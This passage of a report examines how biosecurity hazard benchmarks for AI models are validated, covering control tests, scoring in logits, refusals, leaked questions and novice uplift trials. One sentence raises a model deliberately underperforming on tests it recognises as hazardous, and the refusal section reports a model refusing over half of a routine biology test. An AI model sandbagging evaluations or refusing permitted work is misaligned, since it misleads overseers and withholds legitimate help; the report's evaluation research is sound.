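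The advantage of familiar names returned when the models had to search for the articles themselves. After a single round of searching, it was larger than when they had no articles, and the search found fewer of the relevant documents for invented names. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced the advantage for some models. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may therefore understand the right text when given it but struggle to find it, so an open-book test that provides the text could overstate how well a filtered model would do with a search engine.

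### Familiar facts still help with the text in view

Tighidet and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for familiar material even when models were given the text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, places, dates and numbers with invented ones in ten ways. Rules kept each text coherent so, for example, the dead and injured in an accident still added up to the stated total.

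On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The researchers varied reasoning effort in one model, and more effort did not remove its overall gap. The accuracy of the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all question types, so its error rate rose by nearly 80%.

To test whether models recall the real answer instead of reading the text, Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer to an invented reasoning question matched the answer to the real one. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, and they conclude that direct recall is not the main problem. But the check detects only memory that overrides the text. Memory can also help a model on the real version by confirming a correct answer or correcting a slip. Without this help, a model will make ordinary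 mistakes rather than repeat the real answer. Results on the questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacements give some support to this reading. If strange names and numbers made reasoning harder in themselves, models should have done worse on those questions too, but only three of the nine did significantly worse.

The two studies disagree about whether familiarity helps a model that already has the text, perhaps because their materials differ. Models have very probably read the Wikipedia introductions word for word, whereas the SynthWorlds articles were newly written in both versions. The questions also differ, since those in *MemoReason* include arithmetic and reasoning about dates. In both studies, when the text is supplied, familiarity changes scores by only a few points, far less than supplying the text does.

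### Invented laws and programming languages

Both of these studies changed names and numbers but kept ordinary facts about how the world works, such as that universities teach and cities have namesakes. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes material that specialists wrote with new rules, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or a programming language with its own syntax. Other material alters real facts or comes from very obscure sources. The test has 500 texts and 1,899 tasks, and each text with its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. Models write full answers, and another model marks them against a list of requirements.

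A model solved less than 1% of the tasks without the texts, which confirms that they can't be guessed. With the texts, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. This suggests that learning a new system of rules from a document is much harder for models than looking up a fact in one.

However, the marking makes the tasks look harder than they are. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 25% of the tasks. Many of the requirements concern format, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a format error. The requirements seem mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a follow-up, traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or the supplied text. The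 published scores are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the current leading models would do.

### What an invented-subject score adds to a hazard score

A developer could ask a hazard test's question writers for a second set of questions in the same format about an invented branch of biology. A model's score on that set would estimate how much it gains from cues and plausible inference when there are no facts to recall. This is a better baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing, and unlike the options-only baseline, it includes inference from the question. The Glianorex score can't serve as that baseline for WMDP because the two tests have different question writers and subjects.

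The baseline does not reveal how much specialised knowledge a model has. Suppose a model scores 70% on the hazard test and 50% on the invented one. If it can work out half of the answers without specialised knowledge, and if what it knows is unrelated to what it can work out, then it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, where

*k* = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40

But specialised knowledge and inference may well overlap. If specialised knowledge covers only the questions where inference fails, covering 20% of the questions is enough to produce the score. If it also covers every question the model could have answered by inference, it covers 70%. Both scores are the same in all three cases.

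The baseline may be too low. Facts about real biology are related, so a model that knows many of them can infer others, while some facts about an invented organism are arbitrary. A strong reasoner without specialised knowledge would therefore score higher on the real test than on the invented one. If its true baseline on the hazard test were 60%, the formula would give a *k* of 0.25 instead of 0.40.

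O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, could both take a test on an imaginary virus to check what such a test measures. Neither model can know the answers, so equal scores would mean that the two are equally good at guessing, and that their WMDP scores differ because of knowledge of real biology. If the filtered model did worse on the imaginary virus too, familiarity with the field's vocabulary and typical patterns would be helping the unfiltered model guess, and part of its lead on WMDP would not depend on knowing the particular facts in the questions.

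## How can a harmless control test be matched to a hazardous one?

A model has no facts to recall about an imaginary virus, so a test on one can't show whether filtering has also damaged the model's memory for ordinary facts. Checking that requires a control test, a harmless test on a real subject that makes the same demands as the hazard test. If a filtered model scores lower than an unfiltered one on the hazard test but about the same on the control test, it has probably lost specialised knowledge. If it scores lower on both, the filter has damaged something more general. Both conclusions depend on how well the two tests match.

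### What has to be equal

Suppose that bread is the hazardous subject and jam the harmless one.

> Bread: A dough contains 600 g of flour. How much sugar can a baker add before she should change to the yeast sold for sweet doughs?
>
> Jam: A cook has 600 g of strawberries. How much sugar does a traditional recipe add?

The *solution steps* match because both questions require recalling a ratio and multiplying. If the jam question also required converting the answer to ounces, a model with weak arithmetic could get the ratio right and still fail.

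*Format* and *length* are easy to match, since the same people can write both tests to the same template. If two existing tests differ in format, researchers can give each test in both formats. For example, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' internal activity on knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy tests. Each kind of test had its own prompt template, which could have caused a difference in activity, so the researchers ran every test under both templates.

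*Difficulty for the relevant experts* means that bakers should do about as well on the bread questions as jam-makers do on the jam questions. Equal difficulty for experts does not guarantee equal difficulty for models, which scored far above doctors on questions about the imaginary Glianorex. If control questions are picked until the unfiltered model gets the same score on both tests, some will be ones it got right by luck, and its score will drop when it takes the control test again. Using other models to choose the questions avoids this.

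This pair is not matched on the *rarity of the facts in training text*. Thousands of household recipes give the ratio of fruit to sugar in jam, while the limit for ordinary yeast appears mostly in advice for bakers. A small model might have learned the first fact but not the second even if nobody had filtered its training text. A developer can count the documents that state each fact, but outsiders usually can't. For a test like VCT, which is designed to test obscure know-how, the control test needs harmless facts that are just as obscure.

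Finally, the two tests should be matched for *exposure*. If the jam questions have been on the internet with their answers for years and the bread questions have not, a model may have memorised only the jam answers.

The control subject also has to be similar to the hazardous one, but not too similar. If the hazardous subject were bread, cake would be too similar, because a filter that removes baking books would remove facts about both. The control score would fall too, and the comparison would understate the loss of knowledge specific to bread. Medieval law would be too different from a hazardous chemistry topic, since a filter might damage a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry without affecting its law score.

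### Pairs of science problems with the same steps

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to build such pairs for ordinary science. IsoSci has 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. By their definition, two problems form a pair if they meet four conditions:

- they come from different sciences;
- they have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and inserting values;
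- replacing each fact in one solution with its counterpart turns it into the other solution;
- they need no facts in common.

In one matched pair, the first question is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the pH of a weak acid. Solving either one means recalling a formula, inserting the given values and calculating.

The first problem in each pair came from a published test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote candidates for the second problem, set in another science. Three language models, including Claude, then rated whether the two problems in each pair used the same logic, required separate knowledge, were equally difficult and were complete. Of the 429 candidate pairs, 217 passed, and the researchers kept 144 to balance the subjects.

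Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what models gain from reasoning at length before they answer. They counted a gain when a model's reasoning version solved a problem that its standard version got wrong. Because both problems in a pair have the same steps, they argued, better reasoning should help with both, and a gain on only one points to knowledge. Across five comparisons, 69 pairs showed at least one gain. In 63 of these (91.3%), the gain was on one problem only. They concluded that, on short problems like these, reasoning mode mainly helps models retrieve facts.

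### How many one-sided gains would chance produce?

The 91.3% looks like strong evidence until it is compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a model gains on each problem with probability *g*, and a gain on one problem in a pair makes a gain on the other neither more nor less likely. It gains on exactly one with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*) and on both with probability *g*². Among pairs with any gain, the one-sided share is

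2*g*(1 − *g*) / (2*g*(1 − *g*) + *g*²) = 2(1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*)

If *g* is 10%, the share is 94.7%. The calculation doesn't involve knowledge. The share is high because rare events seldom happen twice in the same pair, whatever causes them.

IsoSci's own rate is lower. The 63 one-sided pairs have one gain each and the other six have two, for 75 gains in total. Five comparisons on 288 problems give 1,440 chances for a gain, so *g* is 5.2%. At that rate the expected one-sided share is 97.3%, higher than the observed 91.3%. Chance would produce about two pairs with gains on both problems. There were six, and a count that high would occur by chance perhaps two times in a hundred.

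If anything, gains on paired problems tend to occur together, but this isn't good evidence for shared reasoning. Four of the six double gains came from a single comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Problems in a pair also share a format. And a model can gain on both problems only if its standard version got both wrong, which is more likely when both are hard.

Reasoning may also have produced little improvement to explain. In the two models tested with reasoning on and off, gains and losses were nearly equal, with 21 gains and 20 losses for Qwen3-32B and 8 gains and 9 losses for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These gains look like ordinary variation between two attempts at the same test. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning model o3-mini had 16 gains and 87 losses.

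### Are the pairs really matched?

Some of the published examples don't meet the definition. In one, a liquid flows at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm across, and the solver must find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm across. The partner problem asks how the flow of gas per square centimetre changes when a membrane's area goes from 4 to 6 cm². The first problem gives diameters, so the solver has to square them to compare areas, but the second gives the areas directly. Someone who forgets to square gets 12 m/s, which is one of the options, instead of 8, and the partner problem has no equivalent trap. Both problems also rest on the same principle, that as much flows past one point as past another, so they don't test separate knowledge.

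Another pair consists of a probability problem about people's oxygen intake and one about salt solutions. Both require the same statistics, and knowledge of physiology or chemistry doesn't help. The published answer to both is 0.6247, which is correct for the first problem, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.88. A model that solves the second problem correctly will be marked wrong, so better reasoning could raise the score on only the first.

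The two bad examples show that a judge can approve a pair because the solutions have the same outline, even if one needs an extra step. They don't show how common such faults are. Two experts with doctoral-level training also rated 50 candidate pairs, and on the 42 where they agreed, they rejected only one that the language models had accepted.

In each IsoSci pair, the first problem was already public and the second was new, so models are more likely to have seen the first. Gains on the first problem alone outnumbered gains on the second alone by 41 to 22. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that the first problems may be harder or depend more on knowledge. Reasoning might also help models retrieve memorised answers, which could contribute to the difference.

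### Supplying the facts instead

Reasoning may nevertheless help models recall facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, because they controlled which facts the models had. They extracted the facts from one model's written reasoning and added them to the question for another model. Ordinary models given these facts did better, by 10% or more, than reasoning-trained versions of themselves that had to rely on memory. Facts taken from a reasoning-trained model also helped the model it was built from, even when that model already knew them, which means that its difficulty in those cases had been recalling the right facts.

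This method is useful for control tests too, but if the model gets a short list of exactly the facts that matter, it no longer has to choose which facts to use, and that choice is part of the reasoning. A baker's apprentice who is handed a card saying "sugar draws water out of yeast" already has much of the solution to the sweet-dough problem. Putting the fact in a page of other true statements about baking would give less away.

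Another approach uses no pairs and instead scores the knowledge and reasoning in each step of a written answer. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) used GPT-4o to split medical answers into steps and check each step's facts against textbooks. It measured a step's contribution to the reasoning by how much better another model could predict the correct answer after reading that step. The two scores are not independent, because a step that only states the decisive fact also makes the answer easier to predict.

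### Three SecureBio tests and one model

For real hazard tests, nobody has published pairs matched as closely as IsoSci's were meant to be. The closest to a matching set of knowledge tests comes from SecureBio, which modelled two more tests on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that experts considered especially worrying. SecureBio gave all three tests to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with the filter that normally blocks biological content turned off.

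| Test | Subject | Images | Score (per cent) | Refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | Routine molecular biology | No | 56.2 | 0 |
| VCT | Virology methods with some potential for misuse | Many | 52.0 | 0 |
| HPCT | Pathogens of high concern | No | 64.7 | 0.1 |

Using MBCT as the control gives contradictory results. The model scored 8.5 points higher on HPCT than on MBCT, which would suggest unusual knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but 4.2 points lower on VCT, which would suggest weakness in virology.

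Differences between the tests could easily produce both gaps. VCT has images, which the other two lack. HPCT's questions may be easier, or its facts more common in training text, since some of its pathogens have been studied heavily. Expert scores could serve as a baseline, but GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took any of the three tests, and that alone doesn't show on which test its lead was largest. Experts also often answered only some of the questions.

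SecureBio's margins of error, between 0.2 and 0.5 points, seem to describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same test. They are too small to cover how much the score would vary if SecureBio wrote another 322 questions for VCT in the same way. The standard error from the choice of questions alone could be as much as 2.8 points.

A second model's scores would make these figures much more useful, because comparing the change in score on each test removes any fixed difference in difficulty between them. If an older model had scored 46.0% on MBCT and 54.5% on HPCT, GPT-5.5 would be 10.2 points ahead on both. Both models would still score higher on HPCT, but there would be no sign that knowledge of dangerous pathogens had grown faster than knowledge of routine methods.

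### Closer matches at RAND and in ABC-Bench

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two sets of questions that look like a harmless test and its hazardous counterpart. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological tasks. The first set had 32 questions that described only what the software should do, and the second had 29 that described a whole scenario with some potential for misuse. Many models scored around 80% on the first set, while many scores on the second were between 30% and 70%.

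Lee and colleagues wrote the scenario questions and the plain questions independently, so the lower scores on the scenarios don't show that models know less about hazardous work. They warn that the scenario questions may be harder and differ in content. Models also refused far more of them, though scores dropped even for models that answered nearly everything. The researchers asked each question once with 53 options and once with none, so the scores for the two formats can be compared directly. A true control for the scenarios would keep all 29 scenarios and replace each dangerous target with a harmless one, such as an enzyme used in baking.

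Lee and colleagues came closer to this in an exercise with ESM3, a program that designs proteins. Models had to use the program on both green fluorescent protein, which makes a jellyfish glow, and a surface protein of the influenza virus. The instructions and scoring were largely the same for the two proteins. The exercise tested only whether a model could run the software, and nobody made the proteins or checked whether they would work.

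Even here, the influenza task was harder for reasons unrelated to hazard. Its data were spread across two databases, while the jellyfish protein's were in one place, and the most common error was failing to consult the second database. The program also came with a tutorial on the jellyfish protein. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused the influenza task or were blocked by content filters, so the strongest models provided almost no data for comparing the two tasks. Lee and colleagues add that the exercise was too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. With ten attempts per condition, nine successes on one protein and six on the other would be weak evidence of a difference, because a gap at least that large arises by chance about three times in ten.

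ABC-Bench (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks in which models use software tools, also mixes harmless and dual-use biology. In a harmless task, the model programs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and in one of the dual-use tasks, it designs the pieces.

These tasks are poor controls for each other. The robot task comes with web search and a simulator, which the design task lacks. An automatic check examines volumes and the order of operations in the robot task, and DNA sequences in the design task. Experts averaged 20% on the robot task and 33% on the design task, so the harmless task was harder for them. Liu and colleagues chose the robot task as another step in the same chain of work rather than as a control, which is a reason to make the tasks different. A closer control, like RAND's, would keep the design task and change only the DNA, using a harmless gene of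 the same length and complexity.

### Two subjects, with and without the text

A well-matched control test allows a simple calculation called a *difference in differences*. Suppose that filtering lowers a model's accuracy on a hazard test from 60% to 35% and on a control test from 62% to 60%. The specific effect is

(60 − 35) − (62 − 60) = 25 − 2 = 23 points

The control test's two-point fall is an estimate of the filter's general damage. The remaining 23 points of the hazardous test's 25-point fall are specific to the hazardous subject. This calculation doesn't require the two tests to have the same starting score, but it assumes that general damage would have lowered both scores by the same number of points.

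The 23 points could still come from a loss of facts or a loss of the ability to understand texts on the subject. Adding an open-book version of both tests can distinguish these causes. Both models then take closed-book and open-book tests on the hazardous subject and the harmless one, four tests in all. The open-book figures here are invented as well.

| Accuracy in per cent | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Fall |
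|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard test, closed-book | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Control test, closed-book | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Hazard test, open-book | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| Control test, open-book | 85 | 84 | 1 |

With the text supplied, the specific effect falls from 23 points to 3 − 1 = 2. The filtered model therefore mostly lacked facts and, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, could use them once it had them. If its open-book hazard score had been 60% instead of 81%, the specific effect would have stayed at 23 points, which would have meant that the filter, or a safeguard added later, had harmed the model's ability to use information on the subject.

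The open-book texts also need to match. If the hazard text states the answer in one sentence and the control text spreads it over three paragraphs, the filtered model may seem to understand the hazardous subject better than it does. Some questions should also cover consequences that the text doesn't state.

The 23-point figure also includes sampling error from all four scores. If the closed-book scores are treated as independent, 100 questions per test give a standard error of about 9.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 42 points. With 400 questions per test, the interval runs from about 13 to 33. The real sampling error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions. However, these intervals don't include random variation between training runs, which a developer can estimate only by training each version more than once.

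Developers often compare a model with other models instead of comparing its results on different tests. Reflection AI compared its model Beam with existing open-weight models and concluded that Beam did not materially increase anyone's capability for biological weapons. This is a sensible way to decide whether a release increases the risk, but it does not show why the models score as they do.

### Why percentage points can mislead

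A fall of 10 points means something different at 60% than at 98%, so it is worth repeating the calculation in logits:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In the example, the hazard score falls by 1.02 logits, from 0.41 to −0.62, and the control score falls by 0.08, from 0.49 to 0.41. The difference, 0.94 logits, is the specific effect. Both methods lead to the same conclusion here because the two scores were almost equal at the start.

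Percentage points and logits can disagree badly when the control test is too easy. Suppose a filter does only general damage and lowers the model's score by exactly one logit on every subject. A hazard score of 60% would drop to 35.6%, but a control score of 98% would drop only to 94.7%. The filter would seem to have a hazard-specific effect of 24.4 − 3.3 = 21 percentage points, although the effect in logits is correctly zero. A developer who used an easy control test and compared percentage points could therefore report that the filter had removed only hazardous knowledge when it had made the model worse at everything.

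Converting scores to logits does not help when every model has mastered a test, so the only solution is to use a harder control test. Two models had perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, and the logit of 100% is infinite.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, treats 25% as the lowest expected success rate on a four-option question and measures knowledge in logits above that floor. A researcher can do the same with whole-test scores by applying the usual correction for blind guessing and then taking the logit. If all the questions in the example have four options, the specific effect rises from 0.94 to 1.63 logits, because a score of 35% is only 10 points above blind guessing.

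The result becomes arbitrary as scores approach chance. When models answer a question correctly 25% of the time or less, *FUSE* sets the rate to 25.1%, because the logit would otherwise be undefined. That corresponds to −6.6 logits, whereas setting it to 26% would give −4.3. If a filtered model scores at chance, a researcher can say that the specific effect is large, but not how large.

### Refusals

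Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a model knows, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WMDP. The usual alternative is a *refusal-corrected score*, the percentage correct among the questions the model answered. This works if refusals are random, but they seldom are, because a model is more likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

Suppose a hazard test has 50 easy questions, of which a model would get 40 right, and 50 hard ones, of which it would get 20 right. If it answered everything, it would score 60%. But the hard questions sound more alarming, so it refuses 40 of them and only 10 of the easy ones. It gets 32 of the remaining 40 easy questions right and 4 of the remaining 10 hard ones. That is 72% of the questions it answered, or 36% of the whole test if refusals count as wrong. If the model scored 62% on a control test and refused nothing there, its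 hazard score would be either 10 points higher or 26 points lower than its control score, depending on how refusals were counted. Without refusals, it would be 2 points lower.

A researcher can still work out limits on a model's true score without knowing which of the refused questions it would have got right. If the model refuses a share *r* of the questions and has a refusal-corrected score *s*, its true score lies between *s*(1 − *r*) and *s*(1 − *r*) + *r*, a range as wide as the refusal rate. In the example, the range is 36% to 86%.

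Two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, beat GPT-5.5 on HPCT by refusal-corrected score. Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test, so its true score could have been almost anything, and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Opus 4 also refused more than half of MBCT, although that test covers only routine methods. Refusals can therefore distort the control score too, particularly if the control test shares the hazard test's vocabulary.

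Lower refusal rates can also change which model ranks higher. On World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2% and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. With refusals counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 scores about 48% and GPT-5.5 at least 50.6%.

Liu and colleagues mark a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts, and add a further mark at 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the DNA design task, but that result counts as low-confidence because the model refused more than half of its attempts.

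Blank answers raise the same problem. On IsoSci, Qwen3-32B gave no usable answer to 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning switched on. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 54% when Abdaljalil and colleagues dropped the problems without usable answers from both versions. Dropping answers that had counted as wrong raises the score however hard the problems were, so the rise doesn't confirm, as they took it to, that the blanks were mostly on harder problems. The model got about 107 problems right, which is 37% of 288 and 55% of the 194 that were left.

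The best solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. If that is impossible, researchers can calculate both scores using only the questions that every model in the comparison answered. The result then applies only to those questions, which are probably the less alarming ones.

### Leaked questions

Leaks can bias the comparison even if both tests have leaked equally. A filter that searches for technical terms will remove web pages that reprint the hazard questions, which are full of such terms, but leave pages that reprint the control questions. The filtered model then loses the hazard test's answer key as well as knowledge of the subject.

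Leaked answers can substantially inflate the specific effect. Suppose the unfiltered model scored 60% on the hazard test and had memorised the answers to 10% of the questions. It must have got 55.6% of the others right. If the filter removed only the leaked answers, and the model then got 55.6% of all the hazard questions right, its hazard score would drop by 4.4 points and its control score would not change. Those 4.4 points would appear in the specific effect as lost knowledge. To prevent this, both tests need unpublished questions.

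Questions that replace leaked ones may be easier or harder than the originals. *FUSE* describes keeping a fixed set of old questions, called anchors, in every edition. If a group of models does as well on the anchors as before but worse on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder, and scores can be adjusted to account for that. However, the anchors have been in use longest, so they are also the most likely to leak. If they do, models trained later will do better on them, and the new questions will seem harder than they are.

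A model may also deliberately underperform on a test it recognises as hazardous, which would produce the same gap between hazard and control scores as a lack of knowledge would.

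## Do hazard scores predict practical help beyond what general scores predict?

A well-matched control test can show that a hazard score reflects specialised knowledge, but this matters for safety only if models with more of that knowledge also give people more practical help. If a bakery already gives applicants a general aptitude test, adding a baking exam is useful only if it better predicts who will bake well. Psychologists call this improvement in prediction *incremental validity*. For a hazard test, the outcome to predict is uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's performance. The existing predictor is general ability, which hazard scores follow closely.

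### Two regressions

Suppose that researchers know the general score *G*, the hazard score *H* and the measured uplift *U* of many models. They fit two equations:

*U* = *a* + *bG* + error

*U* = *a*′ + *b*′*G* + *cH* + error

The hazard score has incremental validity if the second equation predicts uplift better than the first for models not used to fit the equations. These models are needed because adding any variable, even a column of random numbers, almost always improves the fit to the original data.

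*R*² is the share of the variation in uplift that an equation explains. Adding the hazard score raises it by

Δ*R*² = (*r*(U,H) − *r*(U,G) × *r*(G,H))² / (1 − *r*(G,H)²)

Suppose uplift correlates at 0.60 with the general score and at 0.65 with the hazard score, and the two scores correlate at 0.90. Adding the hazard score to a linear regression of uplift on the general score then raises *R*² by (0.65 − 0.60 × 0.90)²/(1 − 0.90²) = 0.064, from 0.36 to 0.42. If uplift correlated with the hazard score at 0.54 instead, adding the hazard score would not raise *R*² at all, because 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. Uplift would still rise with hazard scores in that case, so a chart showing such a rise is not evidence that hazard scores improve on the predictions of general scores.

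Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a similar regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Trials with people can take months, so they would keep human trials for spot checks. For biology, they suggest combining scores on graduate-level biology exams with a measure of how reliably the model follows instructions. They don't fit the regression to any data.

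Their review of earlier trials shows why published results would be hard to use in a regression on benchmark scores. Uplift here is the performance of people with a model divided by that of people without one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial, 1.5 in another with the same kind of written planning task, and 1.32 in a third with a different task. The model's benchmark scores were the same each time, so they can't explain the differences.

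Ratios also depend on how well people do without help. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the internet-only score in a trial where that score was 25%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could reach the resulting threshold of 125%. A usable dataset would need many models, all tested on the same tasks and compared with the same group of people working without a model.

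### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

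The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and harder molecular biology. The instructions gave the goal of each task but not the method, and staff offered no technical help. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This was a weak test because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for (40.4% with models and 18.8% without). At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

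The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the group with models would arise about 6% of the time. That group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5%. But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, so the first comparison is more reliable.

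Hong and colleagues fitted a further statistical model after seeing the results, to combine the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling.

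Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models got as far as each step in 21 of the 22 cases. This suggests that the models gave some help, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who stops early in a task also misses all its later steps, so a group that is ahead early tends to stay ahead.

### Novices with written and computer-based tasks

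Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains with models of the same generation. The study comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Its 57 participants were all biology novices. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects like English, film and psychology, answered questions from six tests, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computer-based task, with or without models. Participants could consult several models, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

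Overall, access to models multiplied accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On HPCT, SecureBio's test of work with dangerous pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with models outscored experts without them on both tests (the experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%). On MBCT, SecureBio's test of routine laboratory methods, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. These comparisons favour the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30.

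Only ten people answered these questions, so one person's habits could affect the averages considerably. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to ask.

Models working alone usually did better than novices who used them. On MBCT, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

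Access to models gave no advantage on a long design task for which every participant received a published paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, though only about 15 people did the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. Similarly, in the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered model nearly caught up once it had the text.

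The main drawback of this study as a test of incremental validity is that it measured uplift with the hazard tests themselves. Someone who copies a model's answers to VCT will get the model's VCT score, and four in five participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once. A model's VCT score would therefore predict uplift on VCT even if it predicted nothing about practical work. Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*.

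### Why models helped less in the laboratory

Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the results. The difference between the tasks probably explains more. A test question describes a problem in technical language and has a known answer, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand.

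Some of the skill involved is easier to show than to write down. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. But a lack of manual skill can't explain everything. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded.

The models often gave wrong answers on a harder task, which was to choose and join pieces of DNA. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A hazard test that included such a task might have predicted this failure better than a test made up of troubleshooting questions.

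Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with access to models scored only about 45% on answers they said they were 100% confident of. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a written test can waste days of work in a laboratory.

Long sequences also make uplift harder to detect. If models raised success at growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8% and had no effect on the other two core tasks, the completion rate for the whole sequence would rise by a factor of about 1.24, from the internet group's 6.6% to 8.2%. That change is far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

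Participants may also have missed help that the models could have given. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a picture can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. A trial could measure how much help novices miss by adding a group in which an experienced user puts the novices' questions to the models.

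The laboratory estimate is also more than a year old, and newer models score higher on VCT. Hong and colleagues caution that later models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could all increase uplift. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors argues for new trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, and notes that four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

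### Has anyone tested incremental validity?

None of these studies tested whether hazard scores predict practical help beyond what general scores predict. Hong et al. and Zhang et al. compared people who could use several models with people who could use none. They didn't assign people to particular models, so we can't use their results to relate a model's hazard score to the help it gave.

Reflection AI ran a small trial before it released Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory procedure. Reflection AI assigned ten of them to Beam and ten to Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against weighted criteria.

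| Measure | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, questions without images (per cent) | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| HPCT (per cent) | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| MBCT (per cent) | 48.5 | 59.3 |
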